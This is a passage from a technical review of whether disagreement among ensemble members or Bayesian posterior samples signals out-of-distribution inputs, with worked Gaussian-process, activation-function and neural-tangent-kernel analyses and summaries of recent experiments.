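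| Image | Entropy, member 1 | Entropy, member 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B (familiar) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C (OOD) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| D (OOD) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Member 1 wrongly assigns higher uncertainty to familiar image B than to OOD image C, and member 2 makes the same mistake with familiar image A and OOD image D. Each member ranks three of the four pairs of familiar and OOD images correctly, an AUROC of 75 percent. Averaging their uncertainties ranks all four pairs correctly. This works even if both members choose the same class for every image, because the useful differences are in their uncertainties.

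In a short proof, Xia and Bouganis also rescale each member's score linearly so that it always lies between 0 and 1, and treat the result as that member's probability that the input is OOD. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the log loss of the averaged probability cannot exceed the average of the members' log losses. This does not guarantee that the ensemble matches its best member. The proof also does not cover AUROC or FPR@95, although both improved in the experiment.

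This explanation also predicts that a better score for single networks should make a better ensemble, so Xia and Bouganis tried the energy score. A network's last layer produces a number for each class, called a logit, and the network converts these logits vₖ into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't depend on the logits' overall level. The energy score, −ln Σₖ exp(vₖ), does depend on it and is high when the logits are low. One network scored by energy did better on average than five scored by entropy, so changing the score mattered more than adding networks.

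*Logit Disagreement* (2025) describes mutual information as promising but not optimal for OOD detection with Bayesian neural networks, and it measures disagreement between the members' logits instead of their probabilities. Part of mutual information's weakness may come from the conversion to probabilities, since members could differ in their logits on an unfamiliar input and still give similar probabilities.

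### Do the results depend on the kind of shift?

Abe and colleagues tested shifted images from the training classes, whereas Xia and Bouganis tested OOD images from outside those classes. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues tested both situations with ensembles of ten networks. To test new kinds of image, they paired each of four training sets with the test images of other datasets, making 16 pairs. Measures of total uncertainty and average single-model uncertainty gave higher AUROCs on average than measures of disagreement, and a disagreement measure came first on only one pair. The results were consistent across three convolutional architectures.

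For milder shifts, they used CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Disagreement detected these shifts better than average uncertainty did at intermediate severities, and about equally well at the highest. This conflicts with the simplest reading of Abe and colleagues' result. If disagreement depended only on average uncertainty, apart from noise unrelated to the shift, and higher average uncertainty always made a shift more likely, disagreement could never be the better detector. It must therefore have carried some additional information on these corruptions. That fits the exceptions Abe and colleagues found on artificially corrupted images, but not their results on natural shifts. Disagreement may thus be more useful for spotting moderately degraded images of known objects than new kinds of object, although on the usual account it should be greatest far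 from the data.

The choice of familiar images also matters. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that average uncertainty may do well because their datasets contain little noise. If nearly every familiar image is clear, an uncertain prediction is good evidence that an image is unfamiliar. Where many familiar inputs are ambiguous, such as blurred scans or badly written digits, average uncertainty would raise many false alarms. *Logit Disagreement* makes this case for mutual information, which in principle leaves out the uncertainty that comes from ambiguous data. The argument is plausible, and benchmarks built from clean photographs cannot refute it. But mutual information leaves out this uncertainty only if members agree that an ambiguous input is ambiguous, and in practice they often disagree more on such inputs too.

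In a 2026 test, Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and ran them on a mixture of 80 percent CIFAR-10 test images and 20 percent photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Disagreement rose with average uncertainty, and it was not systematically higher on the house numbers than on the familiar images. Discarding the images with the highest average uncertainty left higher accuracy on the rest than discarding those with the most disagreement. The researchers also varied the share of house numbers and compared images with equal average uncertainty, much as Abe and colleagues had done. Mean disagreement at a given level of uncertainty fell as the share of house numbers grew, so the networks disagreed slightly less on an OOD image than on an equally uncertain familiar one.

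Aldomà and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the upper limit on disagreement, which is ln M for an ensemble of M members. The limit exists because learning which of M equally likely members made a prediction provides at most ln M nats of information. An extremely strange input may therefore score no higher than a moderately strange one. But this limit cannot explain why members agree on an unfamiliar input.

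### Tests on newer networks

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks trained from scratch, but many current image models are pretrained transformers. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four copies of a small pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Mean mutual information was 3.2 times as high on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100. This is the strongest recent evidence that members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, particularly because the two datasets contain similar-looking photographs.

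A ratio of averages does not measure how well disagreement separates individual OOD images from familiar ones. If 90 percent of OOD images caused exactly as much disagreement as every familiar image, and the other 10 percent caused 23 times as much, the ratio would be 3.2 but the AUROC only 55 percent. In their main detection test, Turkoglu and colleagues used the probability of the top class instead of disagreement. With that score, the ensemble reached an AUROC of 79.2 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for a single network. Averaging detectors that make different errors can produce an improvement of this size. The result is therefore compatible with the 2022 experiments, in which disagreement also rose on average.

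Two other papers from 2026 studied ensembles that need less compute because their members are separate output layers, or heads, on one shared network. In *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026), five heads trained on SVHN were tested on detecting CIFAR-10 images. Mutual information did about as well as a score based on the margin between the top two classes, which had an AUROC of 94 percent. Disagreement, as measured by mutual information, can evidently work well on some pairs of datasets, but the result doesn't show that an ensemble was needed, because there was no single-network score for comparison. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), on satellite images, warns that heads trained with the ordinary loss may detect OOD images reasonably well by their confidence while their predictions remain highly correlated.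 A good detection score for an ensemble is therefore poor evidence that its members disagree.

The newer tests mostly had similar results to the older ones, but they are few and small. They cover modestly sized image classifiers, and none measures disagreement on OOD inputs in a large language model.

Even a reliable rise in disagreement under shift may not help with the practical task of finding mistakes. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, study a mathematical model in which disagreement rises by assumption. Each case has a true label y of +1 or −1, and member m outputs the logit

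aₘ = yμ + u + εₘ

where μ is the strength of the evidence, u is ambiguity that all members share, and εₘ is the member's own noise. The shared ambiguity has standard deviation s. The members' own noise has standard deviation τ₀ on ordinary cases and a larger one, τ₁, on shifted cases. Adding members makes the two kinds of case easier to tell apart, because the spread of the logits becomes a better estimate of the noise. But averaging M logits also divides the variance of that noise by M, so the noise has less effect on whether the ensemble is right. The shared ambiguity does not average out.

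Bernardino and Aparicio prove that, among cases with equally strong average logits, the chance of error is higher on shifted cases than on ordinary ones by at most 0.23(τ₁² − τ₀²)/(Ms²), where M is the number of ensemble members. With τ₀ = 0.3, τ₁ = 0.6 and s = 0.5, this limit is about 5 percentage points for five members and half a point for fifty.

They also simulated ensembles that average probabilities instead of logits, and assumed that human reviewers could check a tenth of the cases. The share of the ensemble's errors found was 13 to 65 percentage points lower when cases were chosen by disagreement than when they were chosen by the entropy of the averaged prediction. The simulations use Gaussian noise, not trained networks, and test the detection of errors instead of OOD inputs. But they show that an ensemble's disagreement can become a clearer sign of shift while adding less and less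 information about whether its prediction is wrong.

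## How do the prior and the activation function set disagreement?

In an ensemble of trained networks, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the prior and how much from the optimiser. A Gaussian process has no optimiser, and its posterior has an exact formula. This formula gives the disagreement at any input among infinitely many members drawn at random from the posterior.

### Prior spread minus what the data explain

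Suppose the functions in the prior average to zero at every input. The kernel k(x, x′) then specifies the whole prior. It gives the covariance between a random function's values at x and x′, so k(x, x) is the variance at x before any data arrive. After training on n inputs whose labels have noise variance s², the variance at a new input x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹**k**

Here **k** lists the covariances between x and the n training inputs, K is the n × n matrix of covariances among the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior spread at x, and the second is how much the training data reduce that spread. The training labels do not appear in the formula, so for a given kernel and noise level, disagreement at x depends only on where the training inputs lie, whether the labels are smooth or erratic.

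With one training input x₁ and no noise, the formula reduces to

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / k(x₁, x₁)

Three kernels give very different results. In each case r is the distance between the two inputs.

- The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−r²/2l²), produces smooth functions whose values at distant inputs are almost unrelated. The length scale l sets what counts as distant. Many papers call this the RBF kernel.
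- The linear kernel, xx′, produces straight lines through the origin.
- The periodic kernel, exp(−2 sin²(πr/p)/l²), produces functions that repeat exactly with period p.

The table gives the posterior variance at several distances from a training input at x = 1, with l and p both equal to 1.

| Distance from the training input | Squared-exponential | Linear | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.86 |
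| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 1.0000 | 0 | 0.98 |

The squared-exponential kernel is the only one of the three under which disagreement rises steadily with distance from the data, as the usual account of ensembles predicts. Under the linear kernel, one observation fixes the slope, so the members agree everywhere. Under the periodic kernel, they agree at any whole number of periods from the training input, however far away, and disagree strongly a quarter of a period from it.

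Under the linear kernel, a little label noise restores disagreement, but the disagreement grows with distance from the origin instead of distance from the data, so it is unreliable for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. With a noise variance of 0.01, the posterior variance is about 0.0099x², which is 0.99 at x = 10 but zero at x = 0, although there are no data at either point.

### Why the squared-exponential kernel resembles density estimation

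D'Angelo and Henning explain the good behaviour of the squared-exponential kernel by rewriting the variance as

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

where the weights βᵢ(x) depend on x and on all the training inputs. The first term is constant for this kernel, and each k(x, xᵢ) is a Gaussian bump centred on a training input. Kernel density estimation, a standard way of estimating a probability distribution from samples, also puts a Gaussian bump on every sample and adds them up. So the disagreement is, loosely, a constant minus the density of the training inputs, which is close to what an OOD detector should compute.

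The resemblance is only loose, because the weights are not those of a density estimate. They can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning take them to be non-negative. For example, with noise-free training inputs at 0 and 1 and a length scale of 1, the weight on the input at 0 is −0.37 when x = 2. Their main point still holds, because every bump is close to zero far from the data and the variance there returns to its prior value.

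More importantly, a density estimate depends on how many samples are nearby, whereas the posterior variance depends mostly on whether there are any. If the noise variance is 0.02 and the training set contains 100 copies of an input instead of one, density estimation adds 100 bumps instead of one, but the posterior variance at distance 0.5 from that input only falls from 0.24 to 0.22. Disagreement under this kernel is therefore better at finding inputs outside the support of the training distribution than inputs in its rare regions.

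In one dimension, the resemblance is close enough to be useful. D'Angelo and Henning split a regression problem into a left half and a right half, and trained on the left half first with a kernel that behaves much like the squared-exponential one. They then sampled inputs where the posterior variance was low, labelled them with the first model's predictions, and mixed them into the training data for the right half. The final model looked much like one trained on both halves at once, so the regions of low disagreement matched the earlier training inputs fairly well.

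### From random weights to random functions

Few people choose a kernel when they design a neural network, but a wide network has one anyway. Take a network with one hidden layer of H units,

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ h(wⱼ · x + cⱼ)

where h is the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Draw all the weights and biases independently from zero-mean Gaussians. Let the biases have variance σ_b², each wⱼ have variance σ_w²/d per coordinate for inputs with d coordinates, and each vⱼ have variance σ_w²/H. The output is then a sum of many independent terms, and by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as H grows. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that such a network becomes a Gaussian process in the limit, and others later extended the result to deep networks. The kernel is

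k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(w · x + c) h(w · x′ + c)]

where the average runs over the random weights and bias of one hidden unit. Both the activation function and the weight prior enter this formula, so neither determines the prior over functions alone.

**ReLU.** The rectified linear unit is h(z) = max(0, z). With one-dimensional inputs and weight and bias variances both set to 1, its prior variance is 1.5 + x²/2, so members drawn from the prior differ more at large inputs before they have seen any data. This effect persists after training. If the only training input is 0, the posterior variance at 3 is 3.9, but if the only training input is 3, the variance at 0 is 0.97. The squared-exponential kernel would give equal variances in these two cases because the distance between the inputs is the same. D'Angelo and Henning also plotted ReLU kernel values against the distance between pairs of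 inputs and found no clear relation, so the comparison with density estimation fails for ReLU.

**Cosine.** If h is the cosine, the product of a unit's outputs at x and x′ is half the sum of cos(w · (x − x′)) and cos(w · (x + x′) + 2c). The first cosine doesn't depend on the bias c, and its average over Gaussian weights is exp(−σ_w²r²/2d), a squared-exponential kernel with length scale √d/σ_w. The second averages to exp(−σ_w²‖x + x′‖²/2d − 2σ_b²), which is small unless x′ is close to −x and the bias variance is low. A wide cosine network therefore behaves almost like a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel.

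*Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) removes the second part by drawing each bias uniformly from a full cycle, so that it averages to zero. The kernel then depends only on x − x′, a property called stationarity, and the prior is the same in every region of input space. The paper derives the same result for sines and shows that triangle waves and a repeating version of ReLU come close to it. A network with periodic activations does not usually compute a periodic function, because its units have many different frequencies. The distribution of the weights sets those frequencies and so determines the kernel. Gaussian weights give the squared-exponential kernel, and weights from the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution give the Matérn family, whose functions are rougher.

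**Radial-basis units** each respond only to inputs near their own centre. The kernel is again a squared-exponential factor, but multiplied by two Gaussian envelopes that shrink as x and x′ move away from the origin, since few centres lie far out. Near the origin, disagreement depends on how close the input is to the data. Far from the origin, no unit responds, so every member outputs only its bias, which the data have already fixed. The members therefore agree on the most extreme inputs. Spreading the centres more widely pushes this failure further out. *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (2020) presents activation functions designed to imitate Matérn kernels. They have the same kind of envelope, and Meronen and colleagues call such priors locally stationary.

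### Do real networks behave like infinite ones?

Practical networks have finite width, so D'Angelo and Henning checked whether the kernels still predict disagreement in small networks. They sampled the networks' weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which moves through weight space like a ball rolling over a landscape where low ground has high posterior probability. HMC is slow, but with enough steps its samples follow the exact posterior.

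Their main dataset had 20 training points from two clusters in the plane, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). For ReLU, cosine and radial-basis networks, the disagreement map from HMC resembled that of the corresponding infinitely wide network, even at moderate widths. All the networks fitted the training data well, but the disagreement traced the two clusters for the cosine networks and not for the ReLU networks. A classification version of the task, with 5 ReLU units, 100 cosine units or 500 radial-basis units, gave similar results, although the formula for the posterior variance doesn't hold for classification.

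They also placed 50 training points in two concentric rings, leaving a hole in the middle and a gap between the rings. Only the squared-exponential kernel and the radial-basis network produced enough disagreement in the hole and the gap to detect outliers there; the ReLU networks did not. Both regions are surrounded by data, and they are where a user might most easily mistake an interpolated prediction for one that the data support.

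Meronen and colleagues used HMC on networks with 30 hidden units and found a similar match between finite and infinite networks. With periodic activations, the networks' uncertainty returned to the prior's level away from the data.

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks on the middle of a one-dimensional curve and tested them on its ends. With 200 hidden units, neither HMC nor a less computationally demanding approximation showed the expected rise in uncertainty outside the training range. In wide networks, HMC's uncertainty intervals there almost never contained the true curve. Members can therefore agree on wrong answers just outside the data, but the test doesn't establish that the prior is the cause, because Sheinkman and Wade did not vary the prior and they suspect that their HMC chains may have explored the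 posterior poorly.

### What happens with images

The evidence for the squared-exponential kernel comes from one- and two-dimensional problems, and it is much weaker on images. D'Angelo and Henning used SplitMNIST, which divides the MNIST digits into five tasks of two digits each, such as 0 against 1. They treated each task as regression with targets −1 and 1, and kept only 1,000 training images so that they could compute the posterior exactly. The OOD images were either the other eight digits or photographs of clothing from FashionMNIST. The table gives averages over the five tasks, in percent.

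| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, l = 1 | 99.4 | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| Squared-exponential, l = 5 | 99.5 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Squared-exponential, l = 10 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.0 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Cosine, σ_w² = 1 | 98.9 | 88.0 | 99.3 |
| Cosine, σ_w² = 10 | 99.5 | 88.5 | 98.8 |
| Cosine, σ_w² = 100 | 99.0 | 89.5 | 97.3 |

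The ReLU kernel, which looked unsuitable in the plane, was better at detecting clothing than the squared-exponential kernel at any of the three length scales. On the other digits, most of the differences between kernels were much smaller than the variation between tasks, about six percentage points. As the theory predicts, cosine networks resemble squared-exponential kernels. With 784 pixels per image, the cosine kernel's length scale is 28/σ_w, or 8.9 when σ_w² = 10, and its row is almost the same as the squared-exponential row for l = 10.

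D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons why the squared-exponential kernel loses its advantage. A short length scale requires training images close to every plausible test image, and 1,000 images cannot cover a 784-dimensional space. A long length scale covers more digits but also includes images that are not digits, because the straight-line distance between images' pixel values is a poor measure of how similar they look.

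For example, suppose a test digit lies at distance 8 from a single training image and a picture of a shirt lies at distance 7. With l = 1, the variance is practically 1 for both. With l = 10, it is 0.47 for the digit and 0.39 for the shirt. The variance rises with distance at every length scale, so the shirt never gets the higher variance. D'Angelo and Henning found real cases in which an OOD image was closer to the training set than some test digits were.

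The ReLU kernel also made errors of this kind. D'Angelo and Henning compared the test digit with the highest posterior uncertainty to the clothing image with the lowest, and the digit's uncertainty was much higher. A detector that accepts that digit must also accept the clothing. But these were the two most extreme images, and an AUROC of 99.5 percent means that a random digit has higher uncertainty than a random clothing image in only about 1 in 200 pairs. The example shows that correct detection isn't guaranteed, but not that the ReLU kernel is bad at detecting clothing.

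Distances between a trained network's features may be more meaningful than distances between pixels. Meronen and colleagues added a hidden layer on top of a GoogLeNet already trained on CIFAR-10 and tried various activations in it. They sampled 30 networks from an approximate posterior and used the variance of their predictions to detect OOD images. On SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, AUROC was 96.1 percent with ReLU and between 98.1 and 98.8 percent with the stationary activations. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training images, ReLU reached 97.4 percent and the two periodic versions reached 94.2 and 96.5 percent. The locally stationary versions did about as well as ReLU on CIFAR-100 and about as well as the periodic ones on SVHN. A defect that appears only very far from the training data may not matter for ordinary test images.

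Another experiment by Meronen and colleagues shows that an activation function can improve uncertainty without affecting disagreement. They trained networks on upright digits and tested them on rotated ones. ReLU networks stayed overconfident. Networks with stationary activations became less confident, although their confidence never fell below about 55 percent, even where accuracy was under 20 percent. The results were almost identical when they used one network instead of the 30 posterior samples, so most of the benefit must have come from each network's own predictions.

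Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, report a more favourable result for Bayesian networks, whose scores outperformed the corresponding scores from ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training images or fewer. Raina and Schmah expected Bayesian networks to be especially useful here because a prior can supply information that a small dataset lacks. But the same caution applies, because their new scores use average logits, so an improvement in those scores needn't come from disagreement.

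### The scale of the weight prior

Two weight priors for the same network can fit the training points equally well and still produce very different disagreement and uncertainty away from them. D'Angelo and Henning showed this with HMC on a one-dimensional regression task. One prior divided the weights' variance by the layer's width, as in the formula for f above, and the other did not.

Without the division, the variance of a sum over H units grows in proportion to H, so a layer of 100 units gives functions with a standard deviation ten times as large. Suppose, for simplicity, that this multiplies the whole kernel by a constant a. In the noise-free formula, the posterior variance is then also a times as large at every input. The average prediction stays the same, so how well it fits the training data can't be used to correct the scale.

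However, multiplying every variance by the same number doesn't change their order, so a detector's AUROC would stay the same, although any fixed threshold would need resetting. The scale of the weights going into the hidden layer matters more for detection because it can change the shape of the kernel. In a cosine network, for example, it sets the length scale. In the SplitMNIST table, raising σ_w² from 1 to 100 lowered the AUROC on clothing from 99.3 to 97.3 percent, although test accuracy hardly changed.

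A deep ensemble has no explicit prior over its weights unless its designer adds one, but its members' random initial functions also have a scale.

### Choosing the function prior directly

A weight prior can imply a bad prior over functions. One remedy is to choose the prior over functions first and make the network match it. Some methods adjust the weight prior until random networks look like samples from a chosen Gaussian process. Others keep the weights as they are and use the chosen process when computing the posterior.

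D'Angelo and Henning object that all the methods they reviewed require the user to specify a region of input space in advance, and enforce the chosen prior only there. One example is the Ridgelet prior (Matsubara, Oates and Briol, 2021), a weight prior that provably approaches a given Gaussian process on the specified region as the network grows. D'Angelo and Henning drew samples from a tanh network with 3,000 hidden units under this prior, and the samples resembled the target process inside the region but not outside it. A user would have to know where OOD inputs will be to get the right disagreement on them, which is close to training on those inputs.

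The restriction arises because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a network's posterior and a typical Gaussian-process prior is infinite, according to a proof cited in *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026). A network with finitely many weights can compute only a small subset of all functions, and the Gaussian process gives that subset zero probability. Comparing the two at a finite set of inputs is more manageable, but it requires choosing the inputs. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) uses a method that draws a fresh set at each step from a distribution over input space. Inputs that this distribution rarely produces have little influence, so it serves the same purpose as the named region.

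Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024), in *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, confirmed the problem and found a partial solution. They use gradient descent to adjust the weight variances and the activation function together, minimizing a measure of the distance between the network's outputs and the target process's outputs at sampled inputs. At a single input, this measure is the squared difference between the two standard deviations. With a flexible activation function, one hidden layer was enough to match the target well on the fitting range, from −3 to 3. The match got worse as they moved the inputs out of that range, and they warn that a network may become either overconfident or too uncertain far from the data.

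They then restricted the learned activation to a sum of sines and cosines. The match now held after the shift, because periodic activations make the prior nearly the same everywhere, so matching it in one region matches it in others. This answers D'Angelo and Henning's objection when the target prior is stationary. It does not help when the prior should differ between regions, and it has the same weakness as distance-based kernels on images. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) again reports that one wide layer with a trainable activation can reproduce the desired priors.

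*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) goes further and rejects priors over weights. It argues that they cannot distinguish regions full of training data from empty ones, so uncertainty often collapses in the gaps, and it proposes a prior over the data distribution instead. The concentric rings show this collapse, but the general claim is too strong. No prior over functions contains the locations of the training inputs, because the posterior gets them from the data. In low dimensions, the posterior of a cosine network with ordinary Gaussian weights distinguishes the two kinds of region well.

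### Does better generalisation cost OOD uncertainty?

People add prior knowledge to a model to improve its predictions, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that this can conflict with OOD detection. They fitted two Gaussian processes, one with a squared-exponential kernel and one with a periodic kernel, to 35 noisy observations of a sine wave covering about two periods.

| Kernel | Mean squared error on held-out data | Log marginal likelihood |
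|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 0.029 ± 0.016 | −27.6 |
| Periodic | 0.014 ± 0.008 | −23.5 |

The periodic kernel halved the average error, though the two error ranges overlap. People often choose between models by their marginal likelihood, the probability that a prior gives to the observed labels. The log marginal likelihoods differed by 4.1, so the labels were about 58 times as probable under the periodic prior. But only the squared-exponential kernel had high uncertainty outside the range of the data. The periodic kernel's ensemble members agreed arbitrarily far away, because every distant input is a whole number of periods from a point within that range.

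D'Angelo and Henning give a theoretical reason to expect this. A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit that holds, with high probability, for a model's error on new data from the same distribution. It rises with the training error and with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. If the prior already concentrates on suitable functions, the posterior can fit the data while staying close to it, so the bound can be tighter, as it was for the periodic kernel. But OOD disagreement requires a prior that allows many different functions far from the data, and fitting the data then tends to move the posterior further from the prior.

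The narrower prior also helps in other settings. *laplax* (2025) describes a later method that imposes Gaussian-process priors on network functions, and reports better predictions with a periodic prior. It recommends such priors for scientific problems, where researchers often know something about the form of the solution.

The experiment shows only that the conflict can occur. A modeller can keep most of the in-distribution benefit and recover the OOD uncertainty by multiplying the periodic kernel by a squared-exponential kernel whose length scale is ten periods, which removes the assumption that the pattern lasts forever. One period from a single noise-free training input, the posterior variance is then only 0.01, so the model still makes nearly full use of the repetition within the range of the data. Thirty periods away, the variance is 0.9999, and the members disagree almost as much as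 they did before training.

The modeller gives up extrapolation. If the sine wave does continue for thirty periods, the purely periodic members are right to agree there, and the added disagreement throws away correct predictions. Detecting distant inputs therefore unavoidably conflicts with predicting well on them. Predicting well on familiar inputs conflicts with detection only when the knowledge behind those predictions is encoded in a form that also applies to all other inputs. D'Angelo and Henning acknowledge that people often encode prior knowledge this way, without regard to where the training inputs lie.

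Their own SplitMNIST results do not show a consistent trade-off either. The squared-exponential kernel with l = 5 had higher test accuracy than the ReLU kernel and a slightly higher AUROC on other digits, but a lower AUROC on clothing.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) addresses a related dilemma, in which training a classifier to be unsure about OOD images also makes it worse at classifying shifted images of familiar classes. It separates the uncertainty caused by a mismatch between training and test data from the model's overall uncertainty, so a classifier can flag an image as unfamiliar and still classify it confidently. This would also suit the sine wave, where a useful system might report that x = 200 is far from the data but that the prediction there is probably good. However, the method learns this separation from examples of outliers. *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural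 Networks* similarly attributes the poor OOD detection of Bayesian networks to the lack of OOD data in their training, and tries four ways of adding it.

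## What does random initialisation contribute to disagreement?

The members of a deep ensemble start from different random weights, so they compute different functions before training. Training brings these functions together at the training inputs. In very wide networks, the disagreement at other inputs is what remains of the initial differences, and neural tangent kernel theory gives an exact formula for it. The initial functions therefore act much like a prior, although they weren't chosen as one.

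### How training changes a starting function

Suppose a network with weights θ outputs f(x, θ), and gradient descent takes one small step to reduce half its squared error on a training input x₁ with label y₁. The step changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of f(x₁, θ) with respect to that weight. To a first approximation, the output at any other input x then changes by

−η Θ(x, x₁)(f(x₁, θ) − y₁)

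where η is the step size. The factor Θ(x, x₁) = ∇f(x, θ) · ∇f(x₁, θ) is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the network's gradients at the two inputs. If it is large, learning the label at x₁ also moves the prediction at x. If it is zero, the prediction at x stays where it was.

In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that neither happens in the limit of infinite width. Every random start then gives the same kernel, and training leaves it unchanged. As He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain, a network that trains on squared error until it fits the data ends at

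f∞(x) = f₀(x) + q(x)(Y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the starting function, X and Y are the training inputs and labels, and q(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹ is a row of weights, one for each training input. The difference Y − f₀(X) is the correction that the starting function needs at each training input, and q(x) determines how much of each correction carries over to x. Rearranging gives

f∞(x) = q(x)Y + [f₀(x) − q(x)f₀(X)]

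The first term is the same for every member, so all the disagreement comes from the second.

### The variance across starting weights

The starting function of a wide network is a draw from the Gaussian process described in the previous section. If K is its kernel, the variance of the second term across random starts is

σ²(x) = K(x, x) − 2q(x)K(X, x) + q(x)K(X, X)q(x)ᵀ

With one training input x₁, q is the single number Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁), and the formula becomes

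σ²(x) = K(x, x) − 2qK(x, x₁) + q²K(x₁, x₁)

Suppose the starting functions' values at x and x₁ each have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.5, and the correction weight q is 0.5. Training on x₁ then reduces the variance at x from 1 to 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which removes a quarter of the disagreement there.

For these starting functions, the variance at any other correction weight q is 0.75 + (q − 0.5)². The variance stays at 1 when the weight is 0, because the correction never reaches x, and when the weight is 1, because the correction adds as much random variation as it removes. At a weight of 1.5, the variance rises to 1.75, so the members disagree more at x after training than before.

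### When is the ensemble a Bayesian posterior?

In this example, the earlier formula for one noise-free observation gives a Gaussian process with kernel K a posterior variance of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the same as the ensemble's variance. The variances match because the correction weight from the tangent kernel, 0.5, happens to equal K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁), the weight Bayesian inference uses. They match at every input and for every training set only if the tangent kernel is a constant multiple of K. The linear model discussed earlier meets this condition because both its kernels are multiples of x · x′.

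Wide neural networks generally don't meet this condition. The kernel K equals the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the last layer's weights, but ordinary training changes the earlier layers too. The starting functions therefore have too little variance, or the wrong pattern of it, for the way the network learns. He et al. conclude that a standard deep ensemble trained on squared error can't be interpreted exactly as a set of posterior samples, even at infinite width.

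They correct this by adding a fixed random function to each member. For each member, they draw a second set of random weights, set its last-layer weights to zero, and call the result θ\*. The added function is

δ(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · θ\*

where θ₀ is the member's starting weights. Its covariance is Θ − K, exactly the part that was missing, so the starting function plus δ has covariance Θ. Training never changes δ, so the tangent kernel stays the same. Substituting Θ for K in the variance formula then gives a Gaussian-process posterior.

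He and colleagues also proved that, at infinite width, the corrected ensemble's variance is never lower than a standard deep ensemble's. The standard ensemble's variance is never lower than that of an ensemble that trains only its last layers, which is an exact posterior for K. The table shows the three variances for the one-hidden-layer ReLU network from the previous section, with weight and bias variances of 1 and a single training input.

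| Ensemble | Training input 0, variance at 3 | Training input 3, variance at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains only the last layer | 3.89 | 0.97 |
| Standard deep ensemble | 3.92 | 1.04 |
| Standard training plus δ | 8.84 | 1.61 |

The standard ensemble is very close to the first posterior here, so its lack of an exact Bayesian interpretation doesn't necessarily change how much its members disagree. Adding δ increases the variance considerably, but this helps detect unfamiliar inputs only if the variance increases more on them than on familiar ones.

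The correction helped in some of He and colleagues' experiments. They trained networks to predict flight delays from the first 700,000 flights in a 2008 dataset, then tested them on flights from later that year. Corrected ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones when the test data resembled the training data, but their predictions deteriorated less as the shift grew. For classification, they trained ensembles of ten on MNIST digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters, counting every prediction on a letter as an error. Among predictions with at least 60 percent confidence, the corrected ensembles had over 15 percent lower error, though their error on the digits alone was about 0.2 percentage points higher. There was no clear difference when CIFAR-10 photographs were the familiar images and house numbers were the unfamiliar ones.

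These tests measured the confidence of the combined prediction, not disagreement between members. However, in the wide limit, δ does not change the ensemble's average output, so the lower confidence on letters probably comes from disagreement.

### Randomised prior functions

Fixed random functions had already appeared in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which actions earn rewards. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer used ensembles whose members estimate future rewards. In each episode the agent follows one randomly chosen member, so disagreement between members leads it to try different actions. But if the agent has seen only zero rewards, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited, which leaves it no reason to explore.

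Osband and colleagues gave each member its own fixed random network and trained a second network so that the sum of the two fits the data. The trainable network cancels the fixed one's errors where there are data but may not elsewhere, so the members' predictions can differ there. In the earlier linear example, where weight decay removed all disagreement, adding a fixed random linear function to each member would restore it at (1, 2) but leave almost none at (3, 0).

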